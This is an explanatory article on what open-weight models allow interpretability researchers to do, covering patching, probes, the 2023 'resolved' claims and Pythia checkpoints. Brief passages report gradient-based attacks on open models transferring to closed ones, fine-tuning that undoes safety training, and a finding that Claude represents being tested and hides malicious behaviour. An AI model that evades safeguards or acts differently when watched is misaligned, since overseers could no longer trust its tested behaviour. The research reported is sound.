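# What open-weight models have enabled for interpretability research, and whether openness makes a model understood

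## What published weights let a researcher do

An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the French company Mistral AI. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through a website or a programming interface (API). Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, and most of its methods need direct access to the parameters. Supporters of open release sometimes say that openness also makes a model understandable. Whether they are right depends on what a researcher can do with the parameters and on what "understand" means.

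### From a prompt to a probability

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the architecture (the fixed plan of which numbers combine with which), they determine what the model computes. Most of the open models that Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined in *The Use of Open Models in Research* have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Their values come from training rather than from an engineer's choices. Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text. A file of weights is therefore a bit like a compiled program with no comments or variable names. It is complete and it runs, but a person learns almost nothing from reading through it.

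Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a text for a model to continue. Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, and as a substitute "she filled up an old sweater with". "Leaves" would be unusual but physically possible, while "water" would not work.

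The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table of weights. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For the position of "with", a head computes a score for each position so far, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up information from the positions in those proportions. A head could therefore bring information about "pillow" to the position of "with", where the model predicts the next word. A feed-forward network then transforms the list at each position separately. The attention heads and the feed-forward network each add their results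 to the list they received, so later layers can build on those results.

All these intermediate numbers are activations. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the activations are different each time.

After the last layer the model converts the list at the final position into one score, z, for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

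p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "leaves" and "water". Separate software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A chat window displays only the picked tokens. Michaelov and colleagues chose the sweater sentence to show that whether the model ranks "leaves" above "water" is more informative than its most probable word, and that text output alone does not contain this ranking.

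### Working on a downloaded copy

A researcher with the weights can record any activation at any layer. One common use is to train a probe, a small classifier that recovers some property of the input from the activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. Sample conversations can show that a model treats conservatives and liberals differently, but they cannot rule it out. If no classifier could recover the user's stated politics from the activations, that would be much stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to them. A successful probe, however, shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

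To find out what the model uses, researchers intervene. In activation patching they replace an activation from one run with that from another and measure how much the output moves. Suppose that a second version of the story has Marissa forgetting a bucket, and that this shifts the model towards "water". Let D be the score of "leaves" minus the score of "water". The researcher runs the bucket story again, but overwrites the output of one attention head with the value that the same head had in the pillow story. The effect of that head is

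(D patched − D bucket) / (D pillow − D bucket)

A value near 0 means the head makes almost no difference here, and a value near 1 means this one activation restores almost all of the original preference. Ablation is a related but cruder method, in which researchers set a component's output to zero, or to its average, and see which abilities disappear.

Commercial interfaces permit none of this. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider exposes internal states. The closest options in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, return the log probabilities of output tokens and raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Both concern only the last step of the computation. Even these are unavailable for the strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop requests for token probabilities unless they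 set the model's reasoning effort to "none", and GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, has no such setting, so it returns only text.

Published weights also let researchers compute gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if some number inside the model, or in its input, changed slightly. A single backward pass yields gradients for all the activations, which gives a rough estimate of the results of thousands of patching experiments with little more computation than one experiment takes. Gradients also guide searches for inputs that make a model fail. Without access to gradients, an attacker has to estimate them from large numbers of queries. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed models from 2023, began as gradient searches on an open model and then also worked on the closed ones.

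Published weights also let researchers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a developer has tried to suppress. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to plant a behaviour on purpose and check whether their methods find it. Some companies have sold fine-tuning as a service, but customers see little of the process. The OpenAI version that Miller and colleagues describe accepted a file of up to 512 megabytes and a handful of settings, and reported only summary figures on training progress. OpenAI barred organisations that had never used the service from starting jobs in May 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

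One advantage of published weights is that a downloaded copy doesn't change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can rerun that half of the comparison. It is due to withdraw GPT-5, released in August 2025, on December 11, 2026. Anyone who keeps a copy of Llama can repeat an experiment on it in ten years, although differences in hardware and software can shift the results somewhat.

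In principle, a company could allow most of these operations without publishing anything. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run any procedure on a model but not copy its weights. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) investigates what access outside researchers would need. Miller and colleagues explain that companies limit access because more access exposes more of their intellectual property.

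Even with published weights, not every researcher can afford to carry out these operations. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, takes at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors at reduced numerical precision, or about $200,000 of hardware before the cost of servers. At its original precision, the model needs eleven, for about $300,000. Shared services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States help by running widely used open models and giving researchers access to the models' internal states. But cost still leads many groups to study small models, and their findings may not hold for large ones.

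### Three levels of release

Developers do not simply open or close a model. They choose which parts to publish, and for research three levels matter.

At the lowest level of access, outsiders get only an interface. The system behind it is often more than a language model, because the provider may have added hidden instructions, filters, web search and other components. Michaelov and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot tell which of these produced a given response. For some purposes this is not a drawback. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, stresses that repeated queries show how a system behaves in practice, which is what someone documenting harm to users needs to know.

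The middle level is the open-weight model proper, with full weights, architecture and the code to run it. This lets researchers study the language model separately from any product, but its training history stays hidden. None of the eight model families that Miller and colleagues reviewed, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, came with public pretraining data.

A few developers also publish a model's training history: the training data, the training code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples. The label "open source" doesn't reliably mean that all of this is published, because definitions differ. Miller and colleagues ask only for sufficiently documented training data, while Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, writes that the Open Source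 Initiative's definition includes the data itself.

| Question | Interface only | Weights and running code | Also training data, training code and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can any system do this task? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How does a deployed product treat its users? | Yes, at the time of the test | Only the model inside it | Only the model inside it |
| How probable was an answer that the model did not give? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
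| Which components produce a behaviour? | No | Open to experiment | Open to experiment |
| Did the test questions appear in the training data? | Only indirect signs | Only indirect signs | Open to a direct search |
| When did a behaviour arise, and from which texts? | No | No | Open to experiment |

"Open to experiment" is a weaker entry than "yes". It means the materials allow the study, but someone still has to do it, and it may fail.

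### Four senses of "understood"

Someone who says a model is understood may mean only that anyone can examine it. This depends only on the model's file and licence, so it is true from release, before anyone has looked inside. Michaelov and colleagues keep to this sense when they write that open models provide "the opportunity" to interpret results transparently. A closed model is not understood in this sense, even if its developer's staff have studied it for years.

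A stronger claim is that researchers know the mechanism of one behaviour. They have identified a circuit, a subset of the model's components that they claim carries out that behaviour, and have experiments to support it. For the sweater sentence, the circuit might consist of some heads that carry information about the pillow to the final position and some feed-forward networks that raise the score of "leaves". Researchers usually check the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces what the full model does when the rest of the model is disabled. This work requires access to the weights, but they don't have to be public, so a developer can do it privately on a closed model.

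An explanation that is faithful to the examples used to find it may not predict behaviour on new inputs. A circuit found with fifty sentences about pillows may break down when the same situation is described in other words. The proper test is to state in advance what the model will do with prompts that played no part in the analysis, and then run them. Auditors want explanations in large part because they want to predict behaviour. Casper and colleagues argued that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot guarantee, without further assumptions, that none exists, while knowledge of the computation might support forecasts about whole classes of inputs. They offered this as a strategy and described thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge.

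Finally, calling a model understood may mean that the explanation covers the behaviours people rely on, such as writing code, giving medical information and refusing certain requests. An explanation of one narrow behaviour can be faithful and predict well without covering any of these. How much coverage is enough depends on the use. The same explanations might suffice for a model that sorts e-mail but fall far short for one that suggests diagnoses.

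## What has been claimed publicly about open models and understanding

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President and the UK Parliament that the AI industry had solved the problem of understanding its models. Later statements in favour of open models have claimed much less, and most are about who can examine a model rather than what anyone knows about it.

### The "resolved" statements of 2023

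At the end of October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order under which the US government would develop guidelines for testing and approving AI models. The Press Herald reported that some investors and open-source advocates saw such regulation as a way for the largest companies to secure their lead. Within days, Andreessen Horowitz and a group of allies sent Biden a letter of protest. McNamara (2023), an engineer who describes himself as a signatory, writes in *Open Source AI* that the signatories objected to the order's broad definitions.

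The letter's signatories wrote that advocates of AI safety guidelines often raise the "black box" problem, which is that people cannot follow the reasoning behind a model's output. They claimed that the industry's latest progress had "resolved this issue" and so guaranteed "the integrity of open-source code models", but did not specify what progress they meant. The signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes the claim in full. The website accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI and so have their own reasons to stress how little anyone understands it.

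The UK version is in Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords committee inquiry. *If Anyone Builds It* places this after the letter to Biden, but the order is uncertain because the inquiry's call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. However, the UK text still describes "America's AI leadership" as crucial, so the firm probably adapted it from something written for Americans.

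Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim to a US Senate forum that December. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) wrote, "Recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". His passage on China is almost identical to the one in the UK evidence, so the three documents are better treated as one text used three times than as three separate judgements.

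Casado's statement also shows why the firm needed the claim. He compares open source to peer review, saying that thousands or even millions of people read each line of code and find its flaws, and he argues that this makes heavy regulation unnecessary. An obvious objection is that nobody can check a model's reasoning by reading its weights. Casado answers this objection in that one sentence and cites no research. The firm also had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz describes itself as "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers" in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025).

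Taken literally, the sentence means that models in general are understood in the broadest sense, with explanations for everything people rely on them to do. Published research had not come close to this. In October 2023 Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported results from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. The method recovered features that each stood for a single concept, but the transformer it was applied to had only one layer, whereas even GPT-2 small has twelve.

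Casper, who also led the paper on AI audits discussed above, argued in *EIS XIII* (2024) that Anthropic had oversold its interpretability results and that this seemed to have contributed to the "resolved" claim. A reader objected that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much remained to be done. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, agreed with the reader and accused Andreessen Horowitz of "bald faced lies to major governments". In another reply, quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, he wrote: "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false." Nanda works for a company that sells closed models, but he was well placed to know what the research had achieved.

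Whether anyone lied depends on what the signatories knew, and at least one seems not to have checked the statement. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" it and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that the claim was untrue. According to If Anyone Builds It, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have corrected the record with either government.

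Yudkowsky and Soares make a sweeping claim in the opposite direction, that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that engineers had of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. They admit that they didn't calculate this figure. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the meaning of every number in the program, but that is a very demanding standard, since an explanation might predict a model's behaviour well without giving every number a meaning.

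They do accept that outsiders can sometimes explain a single behaviour of an open model. Their example is a 2024 demonstration by the research lab Transluce on a small Llama model, which answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce had linked some of the strongest activations to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When Transluce suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work, but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

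### From "solved" to "inspect"

Other supporters of openness were more careful even in 2023. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from the same autumn, called for speeding up the understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms by "enabling independent research". It claimed only that access helps researchers produce that understanding. Mozilla has an interest in open models through its company Mozilla.ai, whose managing director gave evidence to the same House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee inquiry that received Andreessen Horowitz's text.

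Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, came closer to the language of 2023 at a US Senate committee hearing in May 2025, when a senator asked him about AI models from adversarial countries. According to a summary by Tiber Creek Group (2025), a lobbying firm, Smith said that Microsoft did not let its employees use the Chinese company DeepSeek's app, but that DeepSeek's model was open source, so developers could analyse the code and remove harmful side effects. Developers can remove a behaviour by fine-tuning without learning what produced it, so the most natural reading is that Smith claimed people can examine and alter the model, not that they know how it works.

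Microsoft also hosts the statement with the most corporate support, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter to US policymakers dated July 24, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes the background as the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers. The State of AI counted 25 signatures on an early version of the letter, and the later version lists more than 200 organisations.

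Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own systems, but its passages on safety rest on two claims about access. The signatories define open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run" on their own infrastructure. They write that these models let a broad community of researchers and developers "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards" and make improvements over time. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

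The letter's signatories claim only that these models can be examined, not that anyone knows how they work internally. The letter does not mention the black-box problem or interpretability research, and the methods it lists, such as benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), mostly deal with outputs. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the signatories, made a far stronger claim in 2023.

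The comparison with software remains from 2023. The letter opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who let others study and improve their code, and the signatories argue that open-source software "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They then suggest that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. This claim is more cautious than Casado's, but it still holds only if weights are enough like source code for many inspectors to find the flaws. The signatories also concede that open weights carry risks that software analogies tend to leave out. A developer loses control of the weights on release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

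Many signatories would profit from wide use of open models. NVIDIA sells the processors that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Meta and Mistral have released models of their own. OpenAI and Google have a less simple interest because both mainly sell access to closed models. Axios reports that they first abstained and later signed. The signatories also include EleutherAI, the non-profit group behind the Pythia models, and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

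### The replies

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had questioned the comparison with software a year earlier, in a July 2025 podcast interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). Asked whether open models might replace Anthropic's in its customers' products, Amodei said that open source did not work in AI as it had elsewhere, because with software you can see the source code, whereas "we can't see inside the model". He called openness a "red herring" for competition and said he cared only whether a rival model was better.

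Amodei's remark about seeing inside probably meant that nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code. Taken literally, it would be wrong, because anyone with the weights can record every activation. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* paraphrased him as saying that outsiders can see the weights but can't truly understand what is happening inside. On that reading, he accepted that open models can be examined but denied that this access explains their behaviour.

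But the same is true of Anthropic's own models. In an essay on his website, Amodei describes opacity as a problem with AI systems in general and calls understanding how they work "a task of overriding importance". His point counts against the claim that open models are understood, but it gives no reason to think that closed models are understood any better. He also said in the interview that Anthropic was looking at ways to let customers investigate activations through the cloud.

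Amodei answered the letter on July 27, 2026, in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, help competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that they "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards", or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's own wording is softer in places than his "necessarily". His main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years.

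In the post, Amodei calls for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and argues that the tests should be used to determine whether open models are more dangerous. None of the post's arguments depend on whether anyone understands the internals of either kind of model. Amodei's company competes with free alternatives, and Axios reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal.

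A different objection is that open-weight models are not very open. *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* compares them to a cake without the recipe, because you can add icing but can't change the ingredients. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, published the piece in his newsletter after Meta released an open-weight model that *The New York Times* had called open source. He points out that without the training data, a regulator can't check it for biased or dangerous material, and a scientist can't tell how much a model's answers merely repeat it.

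These are questions about a model's history, and Marcus is right about them. He goes too far when he writes that outsiders can't use such models "for proper science", since activation patching and ablation need no training data. He also writes that to find out how open-source software works "you look at the code". A reader replied under the article that the code is the easy part to verify, and that nobody can verify the weights by looking at them. Nobody can do so for models such as OLMo either, even though their developers also publish the data and training recipe.

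The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, comes closest to including understanding in a definition. Its definition of open-source AI grants the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. The freedom to study "how the system works and understand how its results are generated" is only a right to investigate. The Initiative sells no models, though its influence depends on developers adopting its definition.

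It holds that weights alone do not secure this freedom, because they come without the training code or enough information about the data. It asks developers to share the training data where the law allows, and otherwise to describe fully what the data contains and how they cleaned it. This requirement is looser than Young's summary suggested. Checkpoints are "nice to have" in its comparison.

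## What counts of published papers show about reliance on open weights

Published papers give some idea of how much researchers use this freedom to study and how much of their work needs the weights. In October 2025, Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the most direct count. They found 258 papers whose methods required a model's weights, and 27% of these examined the model's internals. In 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3, the researchers only prompted the models and studied their outputs.

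### How CSET made its count

The team chose eight families of open models: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3, Qwen and Qwen-1.5. To qualify, a family needed a model among the 100 most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and at least four appearances on the site's performance leaderboard. The two Qwen families each missed one criterion, but the team included them to cover more Chinese models.

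The team then searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that name one of the families in the title or abstract. They dropped papers with fewer than two citations and reviewed the 100 most cited for each family. Three of the newer families had far fewer than 100 papers, so the total was 557, or 516 without duplicates.

The reviewers discarded the many papers that only mentioned a model, for instance to compare its performance with another's. They also discarded papers that only prompted an open model, because a researcher can prompt a closed one just as well. From each remaining paper, they copied sentences that showed what the researchers had done with the model. A second or third reader reviewed unclear cases, and a use counted only if a clear quotation supported it. This left the 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates. The team thinks its labels are accurate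 but that it probably missed some uses.

Fine-tuning was the most common use, in 67% of the papers. Compression, which shrinks a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and examination each appeared in 27%. A paper could fall into several categories. In one of the roughly 70 examination papers, researchers reverse-engineered the feed-forward networks to show how a prediction forms, and in another, researchers manipulated attention to study how a model learns from examples in its prompt. The examination category also includes attacks, such as altered images that let researchers control a model's output more than 80% of the time, so the share of interpretability papers is probably below 27%.

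For closed models, the team reviewed 195 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used the models, and none involved fine-tuning. Because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, the team also searched for examples of it and found eight papers on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which brought the total to 137 (135 without duplicates). Those eight came from a separate search, so they can't be used to estimate how common such work is.

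The contrast between open and closed models comes partly from this method. The reviewers excluded papers that only prompted open models, so their figures don't measure what share of all research on open models needs the weights. And nobody could have examined GPT-4's internals through its interface, which doesn't expose them. The study is more informative about whether paid services can replace weights. Most of the researchers who fine-tuned or examined open models could not have done that work through OpenAI's service, usually because they needed more data or more control than it allowed.

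### Papers that the sample misses

The papers end in 2024, and the newest model family dates from April of that year. Ranking by citations also favours older papers, which have had more time to be cited. The choice of models is a bigger problem for interpretability, because the eight families include neither Pythia nor Google's Gemma. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for popularity and performance left out models that researchers value for other reasons, such as their checkpoints.

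They also see no reason to think that papers which don't name a model in the title or abstract use models differently. This is doubtful for interpretability, where a paper is often about a behaviour rather than a particular model. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) investigates how Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama 3 models count characters, but its title names none of them.

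A count that starts from a topic avoids this problem. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on syntactic knowledge in transformers. BERT, an early Google model with downloadable weights, accounts for 30% of the results. BERT, GPT-2 and two BERT relatives, RoBERTa and mBERT, together account for 62%. All four are open, but the CSET sample includes only GPT-2.

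Graichen and colleagues also found that only 19% of the studies intervened on a model. The rest only measured outputs, trained probes or observed activations. Researchers had the weights of most of these models, so they could have intervened far more often.

*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, shows a similar pattern in more recent work. Its software extracted 1,026 findings from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The most studied language models were from the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. Almost no findings about closed models came from changing something inside the model and recording the effect. Even for open models, most findings were correlational, meaning that researchers measured and compared something without altering the model.

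These figures are rough. A keyword score selected about 15% of the accepted papers, and the keywords included "activation patching", a term that favours interpretability work. One language model extracted the findings and another checked them. The catalogue also excludes findings about models that a paper's authors trained, so it would omit research that a company published at ICLR on its own closed model. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026 papers.

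### What an outsider can conclude from a closed model

Michaelov and colleagues ask which scientific conclusions a researcher can justify with a given level of access. They name three obstacles with closed models: versions change, the product contains more than a language model, and the provider withholds information.

Version changes affect all research on closed models, including simple performance tests. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, OpenAI offered three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the default could change with each new one. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, and providers rarely disclose the hardware or numerical precision they use. A provider could solve much of this by letting researchers select an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that gives such assurances.

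Compound products have a "credit assignment" problem. A language model connected to a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, so a good score might reflect the calculator more than the model. Researchers can still compare whole products if the versions stay fixed, but they can't reliably say why one does better.

Lack of access to a model's probabilities can distort a test of grammar. The most reliable method is to compare the probabilities a model gives to a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. A researcher who sees only text has to ask the model which sentence is correct, a different task that favors larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Closed models are often both, so they may appear better at grammar than open models when they are only better at answering questions about it.

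For mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations, the authors' verdict on closed models is "No". This follows almost directly from their definition of a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text. Their verdict on open-weight models is "Sometimes", because weights alone leave out the training history, which a researcher needs to find out where a mechanism came from. Several training runs from different random starting points would also help show whether a result holds beyond one run.

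Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some purposes, such as studying how products affect their users. A mathematician can also check a proof no matter which model wrote it. But Michaelov and colleagues reject the common argument that researchers should choose closed models for their better reported performance, since outsiders can't compare performance reliably.

That is a fair objection to careless comparisons, but some behaviours may appear only in the most capable models. If those models are closed, only the developer's own researchers can study the mechanisms behind those behaviours.

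### What laboratories find inside their own models

Much interpretability research would exist without open weights. Companies can study their own models, and academics can train small ones, as researchers have done to study how networks add numbers. So we can't assume that all 258 papers in the CSET sample needed open weights. But universities took part in 87% of them, and Miller and colleagues note that academic groups often can't afford to train large models from scratch.

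Anthropic has published some of the best-known results on closed models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model far larger than the one-layer transformer of 2023. Some of the features represented the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, flattery and deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, because a model can have a feature for lying even if it doesn't lie.

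Outsiders could read the published examples and judge whether the labels seemed to fit. But without Claude's activations, they couldn't run the autoencoders on texts they chose, which is the obvious way to look for cases where a label fails.

Anthropic later traced multi-step reasoning in another closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, mentions that study as one of many earlier claims to have read a language model's mind. The article was prompted by *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), which introduces a method called the Jacobian lens.

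The lens estimates which words an activation inclines the model to say, either immediately or later in the text. Let h(ℓ, t) be the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t. The researchers use gradients to calculate how a small change in this list would alter the final layer's activations at the same position and at every later position t′. They then average over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

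J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

The result is one table of numbers per layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's table and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from the activation's role in a single prompt.

When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it just counted, but the high-scoring tokens in its middle layers included "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". The researchers also swapped one representation for another to test whether such representations affect what the model does. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the researchers replaced "Spanish" with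 "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But it went on writing in Spanish, so whatever keeps its text in one language doesn't seem to depend on the swapped representation.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. According to Dehaene and colleagues, the representations it finds account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer's activations, so even a perfect reading of them would leave most of the model's internal activity unexplained.

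Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on this work and published their responses. Two of them, the cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the paper. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, during the research. They asked, for example, whether concepts enter the model's "workspace" all at once or gradually, and analyses added after their first draft partly answered this. Their questions influenced the paper, but Anthropic ran the experiments and chose what to report.

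Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. He could do this because Anthropic had published the formula for the lens, which works on any transformer whose weights a researcher has. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, now shows the lens's output for several open models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) already includes the lens in its survey of the field's methods.

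A replication on another model makes it more likely that the lens picks up something real about language models in general, but it can't confirm what Anthropic reported about Claude. One of the paper's more important claims for safety is that Claude sometimes internally represents that it is being tested, and that suppressing these representations can bring out malicious behaviour it otherwise conceals. An outsider would need Claude's weights to check this, or the kind of controlled access that companies have occasionally given to auditors.

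With an open model, outsiders can repeat the original experiment. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats a study of how models handle a prompt that contradicts a fact they have learned. The original code was scattered, and many scripts needed major changes before they would run. But the team could download two of the models used in the original study, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and rerun the experiments on the same weights. They then tried the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the findings also held for that model.

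## Observing models as they train: Pythia and other released checkpoints

Pythia is one of the few families of language models with a public training history. EleutherAI released it in 2023 because its researchers had found no public models suited to studying how language models develop. Other researchers have since used its checkpoints and training data to find out when abilities appear inside a model and, in a few cases, which texts make them appear sooner.

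### Matching a checkpoint to its text

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Every model trained for about 300 billion tokens, so those trained on the reduced version, which has about 207 billion tokens, went through their data roughly one and a half times. Within each version, all eight sizes trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in behavior between a large model and a small one can't be due to different training data.

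At each training step the model reads one batch of text, and the training software adjusts the weights once. A Pythia batch has 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which makes 2,097,152 tokens, so

tokens seen at step s = 2,097,152 × s

Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model: one before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to the last step, 143,000. By step 1,000, a model has seen about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of its training. By the last step, it has seen about 300 billion.

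The Pythia release also includes a tool that reproduces the training batches in their original order. The checkpoint at step 1,000 has been trained on only the first 1,000 batches, or 1,024,000 sequences. If a model fails a task at step 3,000 and passes it at step 4,000, a researcher can print out the 1,024,000 sequences it was trained on in between. Those sequences may not be the cause, because all the earlier training text also shaped the model's weights. But the researcher can retrain from the step 3,000 checkpoint on altered text.

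All of this work required more than the final weights, which are only the last of the 154 checkpoints. A researcher with only those weights could still look for circuits, but couldn't tell when a circuit formed, whether it had replaced an earlier one, or how it would have developed on different text.

### Bias, memorisation and word frequency

Biderman and colleagues demonstrated the design with three case studies. In the first, on gender bias, they took four sizes of Pythia (70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They then repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, keeping the text and its order otherwise the same. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

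They then tested the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences that link pronouns to occupations. In their version, a model that always chooses the stereotypical pronoun scores 1, and a model with no preference scores 0.5. Every retrained model scored lower than its original. The 6.9-billion-parameter model fell below 0.5, so it ended up favouring pronouns that go against the stereotype. Bias also fell on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, but scores on it fluctuated so much during training that the researchers left open whether the test is reliable. General language performance barely declined. Because only the pronouns had changed, they must have caused the difference.

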